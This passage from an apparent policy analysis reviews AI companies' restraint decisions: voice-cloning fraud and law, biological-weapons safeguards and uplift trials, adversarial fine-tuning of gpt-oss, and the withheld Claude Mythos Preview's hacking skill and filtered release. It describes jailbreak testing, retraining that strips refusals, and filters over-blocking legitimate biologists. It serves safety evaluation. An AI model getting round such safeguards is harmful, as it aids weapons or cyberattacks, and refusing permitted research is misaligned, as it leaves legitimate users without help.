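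These figures could be too low, because many victims never complain and others do not realize that AI was involved. They could also be too high for some scams, because callers were impersonating grandchildren long before voice cloning existed, and a frightened grandparent who reports that the voice sounded exactly right may have heard a human actor. One victim who wrote to Consumer Reports fell for a call from a supposed nephew despite more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence. The example shows how convincing these calls can be, but not whether the voice was cloned.

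Larger estimates do not solve the problem. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America put AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion after allowing for unreported losses. The federation's estimates for AI-enabled fraud and for all online crime are each about seven times the FBI's corresponding figures, so the AI estimate seems to add little separate evidence about AI. The federation's complaint also quotes the Federal Trade Commission's total of $3.5 billion for all impostor scams, which is 700 times the FBI's figure for distress scams but includes scams that used no AI.

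Even a perfect count would show only the fraud that happened while other companies sold voice cloning, not how much more would have happened if OpenAI had sold it too. 2025 was also the first year the FBI reported losses from AI-enabled scams, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), so there is no earlier trend to compare against. No one has published evidence of how much OpenAI's entry would have increased losses. Assuming, as a guess, that it would have raised them by a tenth, and that the $5 million is complete, withholding saved victims $500,000 that year. Multiplying reported losses by seven would raise the savings to $3.5 million.

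### Rules for calls, voices and consent

American regulators responded quickly to the New Hampshire calls by restricting one use of voice cloning. On February 8, 2024, seven weeks before OpenAI's statement, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2024) ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The ruling took effect immediately and gave state attorneys general new means to pursue the callers.

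Robocalls with AI voices remain legal under the same restrictions as other calls with artificial or recorded voices, as the law firm Wiley explained in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024). The FCC's announcement of its ruling oversimplified this by describing them as illegal. The ruling also left companies free to sell cloning software. It gave the authorities a clearer case against callers they could identify, so it helps less against criminal gangs overseas.

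The NO FAKES Act, a broader federal bill still pending in mid-2026, would give every person a right to control digital copies of their voice and appearance. Donaldson (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, and that it would make people and companies liable for producing or distributing unauthorized copies. Three Republican senators raised free-speech concerns, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, and a Democrat pointed to the duties it would place on online platforms. The bill still needed a full Senate vote, and Tech Jacks Solutions noted that the House committee had not yet taken up its own version.

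The Consumer Federation of America argues that Speechify violates existing state laws, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act and digital forgery laws in Pennsylvania and Washington, as well as general bans on unfair and deceptive business practices. A voice cloning company might invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. The federation responds that a cloning service is more than a host because it creates the audio itself. If a court or regulator agreed, sellers would have a reason to install real consent checks, even though no rule required them to get approval before releasing a model.

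### What restraint achieved when substitutes were on sale

OpenAI's decision probably stopped very few determined scammers. It could only prevent fraud by people who would have used OpenAI's product but would not have bought another, and the alternatives were cheap and easy to use. Most legitimate customers could also go elsewhere, so the decision did them little harm. It achieved less than withholding GPT-2, which gained a few months' delay.

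The effect on casual misuse may have been larger. ChatGPT had a huge number of users, and a voice-cloning feature in it would have reached people who would never have looked for a specialist service. Some of them might have used it to bully a classmate or frighten a relative. OpenAI also avoided having its tool used in the next election hoax, which benefited the company whether or not there were fewer hoaxes as a result.

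Descript's check and OpenAI's later one make it hard for other sellers to argue that confirming consent is impractical. But lax sellers make careful ones less safe. NBC Miami reported that the main way to fake Descript's consent statement was to clone the speaker's voice with another service first. OpenAI's fixed consent sentence may have the same weakness, which is a good reason to vet customers too. A minimum standard for all sellers would partly fix this problem, though it could not cover software that people run on their own computers. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports assessment, conceded to Claburn of The Register that open-source cloning tools complicate matters, but thought American companies should still be pressed to do better.

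## Biological-weapons safeguards in 2025

In 2025 Anthropic and then OpenAI limited what their newest models would tell people about biology, because neither company could rule out that its model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. They had no record of such misuse to go on, whereas criminals were already cloning voices when OpenAI decided not to sell its voice-cloning tool. Both companies still released their new models, and customers could use them for almost everything else.

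Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for concentrating on the biological risks of large language models (LLMs). A virus can spread far beyond its first victims, and cheaper synthetic DNA and standard laboratory kits have removed some practical obstacles that used to stop amateurs. Anthropic thinks a biological attack is unlikely but could do enormous harm, and acknowledges that its staff disagree about the size of the risk.

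### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Its policy required ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic measured this help against the tools available in 2023.

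The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Two outside firms supplied the participants, and biosecurity specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans on the main steps such a project would need.

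The internet group scored 25% on average (±13 points). The Opus 4 group scored 63% (±13), and the group using Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, scored 42% (±11). Uplift, which is a group's score divided by the internet group's score, was 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had reached 1.53 in an earlier round. Every participant made critical errors, including those who used Opus 4.

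Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that threshold to rule out the danger. This caution was sensible because the trial had so few participants. If the true averages were at opposite ends of the stated ranges, the uplift could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Those extremes are unlikely, but the range between them includes both thresholds. The trial also had little chance of measuring an uplift of 5, because even perfect plans would have scored only four times the internet group's 25%.

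Jared Kaplan of Anthropic described Opus 4's performance as "significantly greater" than that of Google search and earlier models, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. The comparison with internet search is well supported for this task because the two ranges do not overlap, but the comparison with earlier models is weaker because it relies on a separate round of testing. The trial also measured only written plans. A real attacker would have to get materials, work with living organisms and persist through failures, and Anthropic acknowledged that writing a plan is a much weaker test than carrying it out.

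The other tests gave mixed results.

| Test of Opus 4 | Anthropic's line | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks that the model did by itself | Below 50% rules the danger out; above 80% indicates it | 83% and 72%, with five attempts |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average, 22.1% | Above the line, but so was Sonnet 3.7 |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | Match or beat experts on more than 80% | Beat experts on 17 |
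| Three days of questioning by Deloitte's specialists | No fixed line | Much more risk at some stages, but errors that would have stopped many attackers |

One of the virology tasks suggested that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but the model did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the weapons questions. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explained that the company was still working out whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and might return to its older safeguards if it did not. Evaluations take longer as a model gets closer to a threshold. Anthropic could have held Opus 4 back until it had an answer, but the extra safeguards let it sell the model in the meantime. It also wanted to start improving those safeguards before a model definitely needed them.

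Under Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, Opus 4 could still discuss most of biology. Separate language models checked requests and answers during the conversation and blocked a narrow range of material about biological weapons. Anthropic expected an attacker to need help many times over a long period, so it focused less on single facts that anyone can look up and more on universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that reliably get past a model's safeguards. Slower but more accurate filters checked conversations afterwards, and the company paid outsiders who reported universal jailbreaks. It also made the model's weights harder to steal, for example by limiting how much data could leave its systems.

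Anthropic never got a clear answer. In April 2026, when it published the *System Card* (2026) for a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, the company still found it hard to be confident whether a model had passed a very similar threshold, and it kept the filters.

### ChatGPT agent

On June 18, OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected its upcoming models to reach "High" capability in biology under its Preparedness Framework. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, expected some successors to its o3 model to reach that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). A month later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. It was the first product OpenAI had classed as High for biological risk, Fortune (2025) reported.

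OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice with basic relevant training to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this. But it reasoned that its previous models had already been nearly at the threshold, and that several improvements could together push a model past it even if each looked minor.

The tests showed a modest improvement. ChatGPT agent was better than OpenAI's earlier models at correcting faulty laboratory procedures, but worse than the median scientist with a doctorate. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, found it roughly as good as o3 overall but better at tasks that required gathering and comparing many sources. On ten questions that required searching the scientific literature and that o3 usually got wrong, ChatGPT agent answered four correctly,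 compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.

Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version of OpenAI's model that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could considerably help people with laboratory experience, such as graduate students, but that a beginner would still need practical skills and judgment. Some of its mistakes could have wasted months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. This suggests the model was more useful to people above the novice level named in OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI had also planned for misuse by such people, and its safeguards covered experts who wanted help with known threats.

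*Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. OpenAI's reasoning also accounts for how small increases compound. But it offers no way to identify which increase crosses the threshold, and OpenAI could have defended setting the threshold one model earlier or later.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all help with weapons and to give only general answers on dual-use topics. A fast program checked all of the product's traffic for content about biology. It passed anything it found to a slower reasoning model, which decided whether the user could see the answer. OpenAI also banned users who tried to create a biological threat, and said it might report extreme cases to the police.

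As with Voice Engine, OpenAI gave up much less by blocking one function than it would have by holding back the whole product, which probably helps explain why the precaution lasted. In August 2025 OpenAI treated the main reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology, again without definitive evidence. In 2026 it did the same for GPT-5.5 Instant, its first Instant model classed this way.

### Vague thresholds and blocked researchers

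Neither threshold specifies how much help is "significant" or "meaningful". A month after Opus 4 came out, Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked whether tests like Anthropic's show that a model could help amateurs build weapons. Anthropic had already conceded in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that nobody had yet established the danger empirically and that there were no solid statistics from which to calculate it. It also could not set a precise target for its safeguards. The policy called for protection against "persistent attempts" at misuse, which Anthropic took to mean putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. It acknowledged that others might read the policy more strictly.

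The wording caused trouble again in 2026. Anthropic has a higher threshold for models that could significantly help expert teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The company admitted that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such teams "significant help" simply by making them more productive. It said it had meant something much larger, comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and would probably rewrite the threshold.

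A vague threshold leaves the decision about safeguards to the company that wants to sell the model, though Anthropic is right that a precise number would have been partly invented. In 2025 both companies used that freedom to add safeguards, but the same wording would let a company under more commercial pressure decide that its model's help was not significant enough to require them.

The second complaint, from within biology, is that the safeguards block legitimate work. OpenAI's restricted category included any detailed help with designing, modifying or growing a self-replicating biological agent, and the company noted that people developing vaccines may need this help. Its stated policy for the general public was to err on the side of caution. Very few people who ask about viruses want to hurt anyone, so nearly every refusal of a dual-use question affects someone who means no harm. Anthropic's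 filters were narrower, but the company said they would inevitably block some legitimate requests.

Both companies responded with vetted access. Anthropic exempts organizations from some of its filters after checking that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its rules. OpenAI said it was building a similar program for work such as biodefense, in which approved customers would get detailed answers on dual-use topics but no help with weapons. Vetted access should work well for a large drug company but is less useful to a student or a new laboratory, especially since Anthropic offers exemptions only to organizations it already has a relationship with.

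The companies also have a commercial reason to reduce wrongful refusals, because they want biologists as customers. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes GPT-Rosalind, its model for biological and medical research, introduced in April 2026. But NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that some companies' policies were still slowing public access to AI agents that use specialized biology software.

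### Trials in real laboratories

When Anthropic activated ASL-3, hardly anyone had tested whether chatbots help people do physical laboratory work. Anthropic had run a pilot in 2024 in which eight people attempted basic procedures. It found no sign of uplift, but all the participants did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. This suggested that hands-on skill might be less of an obstacle than many experts believed. Anthropic then helped fund a larger study.

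*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who all had little or no laboratory experience. Half of them could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, without the safety filters.

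The participants worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had five tasks, which together represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main measure, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), though chance could explain the difference. They also got further through the procedures and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible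 range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

Participants' accounts suggest why the effect was small. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique looks like. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks, and beginners may not have recognized the errors. Four in ten participants in the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

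The trial was far larger than Anthropic's but too small to answer its main question, because so few participants completed the core tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. The researchers also simplified some tasks and left out the work of getting materials and setting up a laboratory. They warned against treating the result as the worst case for the most advanced models.

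Even so, Hong and colleagues' trial is better evidence about real attacks than a score for a written plan. Experts in the field and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, had expected 12% of participants to finish without AI and 27% with it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Hong and colleagues' result probably rules out an effect that large for mid-2025 models. The danger that Anthropic could not exclude in May 2025 was therefore probably smaller than its trial of written plans suggested, at least for beginners.

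AI helps people much more with tasks done entirely on a computer than with laboratory work, where they also face contaminated samples, unfamiliar equipment and steps that are hard to put into words. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which ten people without scientific backgrounds answered biology questions over two months, while 47 with scientific training and programming experience did longer computer tasks. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it.

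By 2026 Anthropic was testing people with much more training. It withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability, but it also ran biology trials. In one, biologists with doctorate-level training had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for producing a difficult virus. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The twelve people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, and the ten using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable, and the best procedure still contained two critical errors.

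In an earlier round, ten people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than those using its successor. They could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. The difference might be due to the extra day or to chance, since the groups were small.

In another trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic attack. The graders found no plan that both relied heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed. More than a dozen experts also questioned the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median was 2, meaning the model would save an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. These trials suggest that stronger models increasingly help people who already know some biology. They can't show whether a beginner would now do better in a laboratory than in 2025.

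A repeat of the laboratory trial could answer that, but such studies are slow. In a post for METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, one of the trial's leaders wrote that it cost $1.9 million and that four people worked on it for more than a year. Four major models came out while it was running. The post recommends running such trials about twice a year and using quicker tests in between. It also recommends that developers build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good filters take months to develop and early use helps reduce wrongful refusals. This advice supports what Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025, but the post limits its timetable to releases that a company can at least partly reverse.

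### Testing the worst case for gpt-oss

OpenAI could not reverse the release of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It postponed the release in July 2025 for more safety tests and released the models in August. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company first wanted to know whether an attacker could retrain the larger model to reach High capability in biology or hacking, and whether releasing it would significantly increase what open-weight models could do in biology.

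Developers had usually tested open-weight models by checking how often they refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about a model that anyone can alter. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI instead took the role of skilled attackers who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

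The researchers first trained the model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell almost to zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as dangerous as they could. For biology, they trained it on specialist questions and on finding errors in laboratory procedures, and taught it to search the web more effectively. For hacking, they trained it on practice challenges from security competitions. They did not release the altered versions.

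The biology training had limited success. The altered gpt-oss model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. It still fell short of human experts at correcting laboratory procedures, and it still did worse than o3 at hacking. OpenAI had placed o3 below the High capability level in both areas, and its internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss was too.

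OpenAI tried to limit gpt-oss's knowledge of biology by filtering hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halving the amount of text from several biology-related sources. The halving made no clear difference, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. A developer that wants to remove dangerous knowledge probably has to cut more training data than this.

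OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three Chinese models that anyone could already download. The comparison tested marginal risk, the risk that releasing gpt-oss would add to what already existed. OpenAI gave this more importance than it had for earlier releases because it could not recall the gpt-oss weights once released. On most of the biology tests, at least one of the existing models scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. The altered version generally scored highest. In SecureBio's tests, it scored about three to five points higher than a version of DeepSeek R1 that could search the web. OpenAI had not given its rivals' models the same hostile training, so the real gap was probably smaller.

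The study is much more informative than a count of refusals, and it gave OpenAI a reasonable case for release, but the margin of safety was thin. In July OpenAI had described its earlier models as already on the cusp of High, and on SecureBio's tests the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3. With ChatGPT agent, the company worried that small improvements would add up, yet it treated the fact that gpt-oss improved only slightly on other open models as a reason to release it. If every developer did that, each release would raise the baseline for the next one. OpenAI's first question partly guards against this, because it sets a limit that doesn't depend on what rivals have published. But people can keep improving gpt-oss for years with methods that nobody had in August 2025.

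Blocking answers on hosted models also protects less when capable open-weight models are available. OpenAI acknowledged in June that other organizations might not take the same precautions. It called for stronger checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA and for better systems to detect new diseases early. Anthropic welcomed the US government's plan to strengthen the checks on DNA orders. Such checks can stop a dangerous order regardless of which AI model the buyer used, if any.

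## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model it had built, and declined to sell it to the public. The company was mainly worried about the model's skill at hacking. In 2025 it had blocked a narrow range of answers about biology and sold access to everything else. Selective blocking was harder for hacking because defenders and attackers often send the same requests.

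By then, Anthropic had been using the model internally for six weeks, since February 24. Early signs in training had suggested unusual ability, so for the first time the company spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behavior before letting its staff use it widely. In tests, Mythos Preview found unreported flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. It also wrote working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) without human help. Anthropic concluded that the same skill could speed up attacks if anyone could buy access to the model, and offered it to a small number of partners for defensive work.

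### What the tests measured

The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. The first two results come from Anthropic, and the other two come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws in open-source software, 1,507 tasks | 67% | 83% |
| Working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 attempts |
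| Average progress through a 32-step simulated attack on a company network | 16 steps | 22 steps |
| Completing that attack from start to finish | Never | 3 of 10 attempts |

The Firefox result is the most dramatic, but it needs qualification. Anthropic tested the models on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in one version of the browser and that Mozilla, its maker, had fixed in the next. The test setup left out several of the browser's defenses, so a success would not have been enough to take over somebody's computer. Almost all the successes also relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still beat the older models, and across both versions of the test it exploited four flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one. The 181 successes are therefore better evidence that the model could reliably exploit a few flaws than that it could exploit many.

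AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is better evidence because AISI had no commercial interest in the model. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of AISI's expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI estimated that the simulated network attack would take a person 20 hours. But nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but that it could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

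AISI later tested a newer version of the model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version completed the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Anthropic thus had much firmer grounds for its decision than OpenAI had for withholding GPT-2.

### A decision outside the written policy

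Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card, the technical document it published with the announcement, that its decision did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The system card used the version of the policy rewritten in February to assess four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, harmful actions by the model itself, and AI that greatly accelerates research. The four did not include criminals using the model to hack. Overall, Anthropic concluded under the policy that catastrophic risk remained low.

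Anthropic's own rules apparently allowed it to put Mythos Preview on general sale in April with the usual filters on biology. The company deserves some credit for not doing so. Its managers noticed a danger that the policy did not cover and gave up sales because of it.

But it is also hard to hold a company to a decision that its rules did not require. There was no set threshold for how much hacking ability was too much, or list of safeguards that would make a release acceptable. Anthropic said it hoped to offer similar models to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse, but Anthropic itself would decide when they could. It could have lifted the restriction the next day without breaking any commitment in the policy. A law that only made the policy binding would not have required the restriction either.

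A written rule about hacking would not necessarily have been stricter. OpenAI's policy did have thresholds for hacking, and the company had classed GPT-5.4 as "High" under them but still sold it to the public with safeguards. GPT-5.4 was weaker than Mythos Preview, so the two decisions aren't directly comparable. Still, outsiders mainly learn from a threshold what a company has promised to do when a model reaches it, and the promise may be to sell the model with filters.

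### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its program for partners Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven other launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google, Apple, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to pay for this use, and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations.

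The terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic used automated monitors to detect three kinds of activity: clearly prohibited work, such as building a computer worm; high-risk work with some legitimate uses, such as writing exploits; and common work with some potential for harm, such as searching for flaws. It blocked none of these because its partners needed to do much of this work. Protection therefore depended mostly on the checks on who could get access.

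Anthropic planned to give defenders a head start, like the defender-only period that Landolt and colleagues had modeled. It expected other companies to build similar models, perhaps without safeguards, and wanted the owners of the most widely used software to find and fix its flaws first. In June it estimated that many rivals would catch up within 6 to 12 months.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

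The model made flaws easy to find. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May 22, says the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, meaning those rated high or critical. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

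Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. About 91% of those checked were real, and 62% were both real and serious. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

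Some of this gap arose because many of the reports were only weeks old and a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. But people also had to reproduce each flaw, check whether somebody had already fixed it, write a report, and design and ship a repair. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

The count of fixes grew over the following six months, though how much depends on which of Anthropic's figures one uses.

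| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found in open-source projects | Fixes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 23,019 | 75, serious flaws only |
| Early September | 26,153 | 202 in the itemized ledger, 421 on the dashboard |
| November 2 | 37,966 | 217 in the itemized ledger |
| November 30 | No figure | 629 |

The September figures come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Garrity noticed that Anthropic's public dashboard did not match its itemized ledger of flaws. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) cited the ledger's later count of 217 fixes and called the results "a staggering failure". *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the same number in the trade press.

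That number is probably too low. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later tally from Anthropic's disclosure program: maintainers had patched 629 of 5,087 flaws across 680 projects, or about one in eight. This fits the dashboard's 421 in September much better than the ledger's count. VulnCheck itself had traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger listed as fixed. However, outsiders can't check every fix behind the larger totals, which is a fair complaint about a project that relies so heavily on trust.

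All these counts also leave out much of what partners repaired in their own products. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone outnumber the 217 in the ledger. Anthropic sold corporate customers a scanning tool built on the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7, and businesses using it patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic explained that these companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. The open-source counts probably understate how much Project Glasswing helped software with paid security teams, and the headline total of 10,000 probably overstates how much it helped other software.

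The severity ratings were inflated too. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers only 51.3%, as Garrity found.

Meanwhile, other people were finding some of the same flaws. The ledger listed 2 such duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. If independent researchers could find a flaw while it waited in Anthropic's queue, an attacker might have found it too.

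By October, people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic responded with a free service that scans projects that sign up but leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received through the service, accepted six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine.

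In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the time before the company publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The 30-day limit was due to apply from January 2027. Shorter limits give attackers less time to exploit a flaw in secret, but put more pressure on volunteers who were already asking for a slower pace.

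### OpenAI's vetted models

OpenAI responded a week after the Mythos announcement with a more open form of vetted access. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber on April 14. OpenAI had trained this version of an existing model to refuse fewer security requests and to analyze software without its source code. OpenAI first gave the model to a limited group of vetted security companies, organizations and researchers. It also extended its wider program, Trusted Access for Cyber, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, who met fewer refusals from OpenAI's ordinary models.

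The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) called GPT-5.4-Cyber OpenAI's answer to Mythos. For the basic check, Willison wrote, users photographed a government ID and a company called Persona verified it. The check proves a user's identity but not their intentions, so OpenAI required more evidence for its higher tiers.

OpenAI objected in principle to choosing a small group of defenders. It did not consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wanted objective criteria that computers could increasingly apply. This approach reaches small security teams that Anthropic's list left out. But OpenAI was also offering a weaker model, so letting in more people was less risky. It had launched its access program in February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it can't have been following Anthropic's example.

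In late April OpenAI put a stronger model, GPT-5.5, on general sale with safeguards. AISI found that it completed the simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, as the first version of Mythos Preview had, so a rival's public model had matched the withheld one on that test in little more than two weeks. Two weeks after GPT-5.5's release, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a version for defenders.

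### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic kept widening access in the meantime, and on June 2 it expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 additional organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company said there that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. The difficulty was making them both strong and precise.

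On June 9, one week later and 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and called its safeguards robust enough. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but part of the explanation seems to be that Anthropic accepted less precise safeguards. It wrote that it had made them cautious to release the model quickly, and that they would catch some harmless requests. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Axios the same thing (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

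Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on the same day to its existing partners, but the two have different filters. When separate AI systems detect a request to Fable 5 about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Mythos 5 has no such cybersecurity filters. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists the model with the biology filters off and the hacking filters on.

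This design let most customers use nearly the full model. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions never triggered a switch. But most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, so a biologist would have noticed the filters constantly, while an accountant might never have seen them. Anthropic later loosened the biology filters to reduce false alarms, according to its page *Claude Fable 5.2*.

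Opus 4.8 is less capable at hacking than Mythos 5, but it could still be used to do harm. It completed 16.6% of one set of simulated attacks, compared with 36.7% for Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, which one outside tester found less robust than Fable 5's.

The evidence for Fable 5's filters was good but incomplete. Outsiders who were offered rewards for breaking them spent more than 1,000 hours trying and found no universal jailbreak. In another company's test, Fable 5 refused every harmful single request about hacking, including requests disguised with 30 publicly known tricks. But AISI made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic acknowledged that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch attackers first. To help, it began keeping all customer traffic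 on these models for 30 days, including business traffic.

Defenders were still far from finished fixing flaws when Fable 5 went on sale, so they depended on its filters. Researchers customarily give software companies 90 days before publishing a flaw in their product, and that period had not yet ended for a flaw reported on April 7. As long as the filters worked, defenders kept most of their head start over Fable 5's users, but the filters did not protect them from other companies' models.

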